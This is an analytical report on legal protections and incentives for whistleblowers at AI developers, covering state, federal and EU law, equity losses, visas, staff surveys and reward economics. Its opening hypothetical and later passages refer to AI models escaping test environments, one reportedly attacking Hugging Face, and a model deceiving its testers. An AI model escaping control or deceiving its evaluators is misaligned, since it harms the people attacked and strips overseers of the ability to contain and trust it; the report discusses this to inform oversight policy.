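Suppose an engineer is testing whether a new model can break into other computers. She believes it could escape from its test environment, as an OpenAI model did before it attacked Hugging Face. The company has broken no law. She tells a regulator, and the company fires her.

| Law | In force? | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if she is a covered employee and the escape could be catastrophic |
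| New York's general law | Yes | Probably, if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies |
| Illinois's general law | Yes | Probably |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Probably, if the company had failed to respond properly |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Only if she can point to an actual or likely breach |

In California, her job probably makes her a covered employee, and an escape would count as a model evading its developer's control. But the harm may be too small to qualify, because the Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anybody or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. She would need a reason to believe that her model could do much worse, such as evidence that it could attack a hospital network or a power grid.

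She must also choose the right office. If the danger breaks no law, SB 53 lets her report it to the attorney general but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Her position is much stronger if the company promised in its published framework to isolate models during tests and did not do so. She would then be reporting a breach of SB 53, which any employee can report to any government agency, whatever the size of the danger.

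New York and Illinois do not require a catastrophe, so she would mainly have to show that the danger was specific. Sayidali and colleagues, who consider a similar case, write that most laws protect only reports of illegal conduct and name New York as the only state exception, but Illinois's general act has the same danger standard as New York's. Before 2026 a company could have called an escape speculative, but after several real escapes it would find it harder to dismiss a test result showing how this model might get out.

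The federal bill would not require her to predict 50 casualties either, but it would protect reports of a failure to respond to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. If she contacted a regulator while her managers were still deciding what to do, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she raised the problem internally first and kept a record of the answer.

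Her case is uncertain in Europe because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the company planned to release the model, she could argue that it was already neglecting its duty to assess systemic risks. If the model was experimental and only for internal use, she might have no breach to report.

In either California or New York, she would be wise to describe the danger in her report but leave out code and details of how the company trained the model until a lawyer has advised her. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and her case involves none. California's SB 53 stops a company from enforcing a contract against a protected disclosure, but New York's general law has no such clause.

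Even a protected report might not stop the test. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

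## Where AI developers differ from earlier whistleblowers

Most insiders in the older cases reported harm that had already happened or a fault that somebody could inspect. Staff at AI companies more often warn that a legal product may become dangerous later. They also tend to own more equity, have more competing companies eager to hire them and work for companies that describe safety as their purpose. Some of these differences give them more to lose by speaking out or make their warnings less effective, while others help them.

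### Legal, uncertain and disputed dangers

Reporting a danger that breaks no law is riskier for the insider, because fewer laws protect the person who reports it. The report is also less likely to succeed. The inspectors at Theranos had rules to enforce, but an official who hears that a new AI model deceives its testers may have none.

OpenAI insiders tried to get around this in their 2024 complaint to the SEC. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that the complaint treated broken safety promises as a way of misleading investors. They point out that this approach would not help staff at a company that had made no such promises. It could even encourage companies to promise less.

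Forecasts are also hard to prove. If managers act on a warning, the accident never happens, and whoever gave the warning can't show that it would have. If they ignore it, years may pass before anyone knows who was right. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 make it easier to warn of another escape, but they offer little evidence to someone who fears a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

Experts disagree about the gravest dangers of AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the American think tank IST, reports a 2026 survey of people who work in national security. A third of them expected AI to slip permanently out of human control within ten years, and forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050. An employee of an AI company can therefore find respected people who share the worry, but the company can find others who don't. In the engineering cases,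 outside experts eventually backed at least part of each warning, but a panel on AI risk might be divided.

Critics also complain that AI warnings lack detail. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in 2024, the technology newsletter Platformer asked *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* It noted that Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in a *New York Times* article about the letter, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer thought such letters failed to connect general fears to particular products and decisions, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have stopped the signatories from saying more.

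Confidentiality explains only some of the vagueness. By his own account, Jacob Coxon had seen no compromise on safety to report when he left Anthropic in 2026. That November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought AI's power was dangerously outgrowing human control. That many people are hard to dismiss as one person with a grudge, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. The criticism of vagueness is less fair to the anonymous insiders who revealed specific cuts to safety testing.

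### Equity, a small industry and visas

Losing equity can hurt more than losing a salary, because a new job replaces the salary but seldom replaces shares that have multiplied in value since the company granted them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, argues that fear of losing equity stops staff from telling the government about dangerous activities.

Once employees can sell their shares, the money may instead make it easier for them to speak out. Frances Haugen could afford to speak because of her investments, and a researcher who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can pay a lawyer and live for years without a salary. Employees are probably easiest to silence shortly before they expect to sell.

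Colleagues own shares too, so a whistleblower whose disclosure could lower the share price may meet more hostility than an engineer at a public railway would. Platformer suggests that the prospect of equity worth millions helps explain why most OpenAI staff threatened to quit in 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired.

The industry is also small. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, guesses in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that only hundreds or low thousands of people worldwide will be able to spot the most serious problems over the next few years. This makes it hard for a whistleblower to stay anonymous. If eight people saw a test result, the company has only eight people to question about a leak. Beri and Baker also expect whistleblowers to suffer serious social harm, because AI researchers often work and socialise in the same circle.

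But AI companies compete hard for these researchers, which makes it difficult to blacklist them. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI, and a third, Jacob Hilton, runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center. By contrast, only two of the 22 drug industry insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed still worked in that industry. This comparison may understate the career risk in AI, because the three signed an open letter that disclosed no secrets, and a rival might hesitate to hire somebody who had copied documents.

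Foreign staff in the United States may also risk having to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation case takes much longer, so even an employee who eventually wins may have to leave first. A well-known researcher could probably find a new sponsor in time, but a junior one whose employer has called them a leaker might not. There is little direct evidence of how often this keeps AI staff quiet.

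Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas. The United States reserves these visas for people who help investigate crime or terrorism, so they would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes proposed federal laws that would pay people of any nationality for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, but these rewards would not give recipients the right to stay in the country.

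### Safety missions and a worried public

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory devoted to building AI safely, and Anthropic describes safety as central to its purpose. Such companies attract people who look for dangers and want to report them. These companies are also easier to embarrass, which may help explain why OpenAI dropped its exit contracts so quickly. AIWI says Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

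A safety mission can also keep people quiet. Employees who think their company is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would put a worse company in the lead. They may also wait too long to object. Platformer describes how several technology companies hired idealists to build safeguards, gradually took away their resources, and broke up their teams after some of them spoke out. Employees who stay loyal through the cuts may have lost their access to evidence and most of their influence by the time they object.

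Public concern about AI makes it easier for insiders to get attention. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz had to challenge Theranos when most people admired it, whereas Transformer describes voters as overwhelmingly sceptical about AI and in favour of regulating it. An AI developer that punishes a critic now risks more bad publicity. But another general warning adds little when the public is already worried, so disclosing a fact people don't know, such as the cancellation of a safety test, is likely to matter more.

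### What AI staff say about reporting

The few surveys of AI staff suggest that many would not know where to take a concern. In an AIWI survey of employees at frontier developers, summarised by The Cognitive Revolution, most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was serious. None was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively.

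The unanimous answer about regulators suggests a small or like-minded sample. People who already doubt their employer are also more likely to answer a whistleblower group's survey, so these figures probably overstate distrust among AI staff as a whole. The figures date from before SB 53 took effect. Still, they resemble the results of the survey of US federal employees, in which expecting no action was the most common reason for not reporting.

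Wilson and colleagues, several of whom campaign for whistleblower laws, quote anonymous comments from AI employees. One expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew of no government channel and believed using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A third thought anonymously telling journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured route. An insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's procedures.

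Other research suggests that the silence extends to ordinary discussion. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found people held back because they feared for their reputation. The University of Manchester says its research found that AI engineers know about ethical risks but workplace culture stops them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. When workers don't raise their doubts in meetings, managers lose the easiest chance to fix a problem.

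AIWI has worked with Coventry University on another survey, covering Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to detect impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not rank the companies, so the results may not help a researcher choose between employers.

### How large should a reward be?

Economists have tried to calculate how much a government should pay whistleblowers. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it. The employee loses something by reporting, such as friends, health or future jobs. The employee can also make a false report, which might succeed.

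In this model, the reward should rise with the harm a whistleblower suffers for reporting, but only up to a point. When that harm is very great, the best reward is zero, because society loses more from it than from the offence. False reports have a similar effect. If they can get honest companies fined, companies gain less by obeying the law, so the government must pay larger rewards to make offenders fear exposure. When the risk of false reports is high enough, a reward that deters offenders would attract too many false reports, and the government should again pay nothing.

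Givati (2017) argues in *Of Snitches and Riches* that whistleblower rewards should be higher when an offence is very profitable compared with the penalty, and when true reports often fail. Young employees at a start-up may also need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement, because they have more future earnings to lose.

These conditions fit AI well. Being first with a powerful AI model could be worth far more than most fines, staff have a lot to lose, and regulators may struggle to judge technical claims. Regulators who often miss real dangers may also act on false alarms. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* describes a theoretical model in which severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, but this combination works only if courts are accurate enough. In AI, tougher penalties might also deter honest employees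 from reporting when they are unsure of their forecasts.

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, ask how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish offenders. They leave out rewards. The answer depends on whether whistleblowers want to clear their conscience, benefit society or hurt their employer. In general, the best policy is neither to impose the largest possible penalty nor to pursue every tip.

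An insider's motive for reporting could matter a great deal in AI. Someone who wants to clear their conscience may report regardless of the consequences. Someone who wants to benefit society might stay silent if a huge fine would cripple a company they consider safer than its rivals. The same fine would encourage a colleague with a grudge to report.

### When an award would cover lost equity

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in equity by reporting an offence. If the government fined her company $1 million and paid her 30% of it, she would receive $300,000 and be $1.7 million worse off, before tax and legal fees. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the SEC pays awards only when the penalty exceeds $1 million.

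For 30% of the fine to equal $2 million, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million. But she can't be sure of an award. If the government pays in only one case out of three, the award must be $6 million for her to break even on average, and the fine must be $20 million:

1/3 × 30% × $20 million = $2 million

| Chance of an award | Fine needed if she gets 30% | Fine needed if she gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
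| Certain | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| One in three | $20 million | $60 million |
| One in ten | $67 million | $200 million |

Even a $20 million fine leaves her with a two in three chance of losing $2 million and getting nothing in return, a gamble many people would refuse. She would also have to wait years for the money. But she might keep some of her equity, and she may be willing to lose money to prevent harm. If reporting carried only a 50% risk of losing the equity, all the fines in the table would halve.

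Existing AI laws are far from these figures. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and pays no rewards. The SEC pays rewards, but Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current chairman. Stopping companies from taking the equity would be simpler. *Certified Safe* calls for companies to guarantee that they will not interfere with vested benefits in retaliation for criticism about risks. If the engineer's $2 million had already vested, this guarantee would protect it without any fine.

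Very large rewards could also do harm. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a model in which most employees stop reporting internally once the outside reward passes a certain size, because they lose the money if the company fixes the problem early. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business) describes another model, in which managers respond to very large rewards by telling staff less about defects, so fewer defects get fixed. At an AI developer, this could mean withholding test results that safety researchers need to do their jobs. Higher rewards did not reduce internal reports in the False Claims Act cases, but those employees mostly reported fraud, which is easier to recognise than a future danger.

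### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a central office to receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. It would pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, possibly more than the SEC's 10% to 30% because AI staff give up such lucrative careers. The award would have to be smaller than the fine so that an employee and employer couldn't arrange an offence and split the profit.

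People could report anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and an advice service would help those who were unsure whether they had seen a violation. Beri and Baker also want enough staff to investigate properly. They cite criticism that the SEC's programme has had only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. They would expand the scheme gradually, since companies might use a very generous scheme as an excuse to resist audits.

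Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Their evidence on rewards is indirect, because only four of their 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. They cite Givati's finding that rewards should rise with the whistleblower's personal losses, but not his conclusion that the best reward eventually falls to zero.

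The office would work best for clear offences with large fines, such as smuggling AI chips. It could not pay anyone for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share. Protecting whistleblowers suits those cases better. Wilson and colleagues propose protecting people who report significant risks to the public or broken public commitments, including contractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

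AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) reports that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering only 17% of the large corporate frauds they studied. These figures cover frauds that had already happened, so they don't show how well insiders predict accidents.

### Independent advice and joint disclosure

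New laws take years, but support groups can help employees now. Through AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an insider can send a question using Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. AIWI and the insider choose independent experts, and AIWI arranges an anonymous exchange in which the insider need not reveal secrets. This could help the many employees who doubt their own judgement, although an expert may struggle to answer without the confidential details.

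Psst, a non-profit that helped produce Wilson and colleagues' paper, offers an encrypted online deposit where employees can leave information and wait to see whether others have related concerns. Suppose five engineers have each noticed part of a problem, and each will speak only if at least two others do. If they cannot find one another, all five stay silent.

Wilson and colleagues use Boeing to argue for joint disclosure. After the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees went public. Each had seen safety hazards, but they did not know about one another and so could not show how the problems were connected. A group is also harder to dismiss or discredit than one person.

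The number of people who report a concern can overstate the evidence for it, however, because five colleagues who have read the same worrying memo do not provide five independent pieces of evidence. The law also seldom protects people who give confidential material to a private group, so employees are safest if they consult a lawyer before depositing it.

### Audits or concerned staff

Regulators could make developers report incidents and open their systems to auditors, since safety arguably should not depend on whether one engineer will risk $2 million. Auditors can examine a danger that breaks no law, and they don't have to accuse their own employer. *Certified Safe* goes further and examines how the government could require approval for advanced AI.

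But auditors depend on what a company shows them, and Theranos evaded outside checks until insiders spoke up. *Certified Safe* itself recommends rewarding and protecting whistleblowers to make approval rules easier to enforce. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers shows the danger of self-policing, though the reasons for the dismissals remain disputed.

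Worried employees' remaining option is to stay and use their ordinary influence, as Sophie Zhang did at Facebook and Google's privacy staff reportedly did over Dragonfly. Staff who leave lose access to information, and those who remain may be less concerned about safety.

Employees who stay to push for change can succeed only if managers listen. Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, says the company removed him from the project after he took his concerns to the board. AIWI wants companies to publish their reporting policies and data on how well those policies work. Figures on response times and retaliation complaints would help employees judge whether an internal report is worth making. Without these figures, someone who stays may wait years for change that never comes, while each new equity grant makes it more expensive to speak out.
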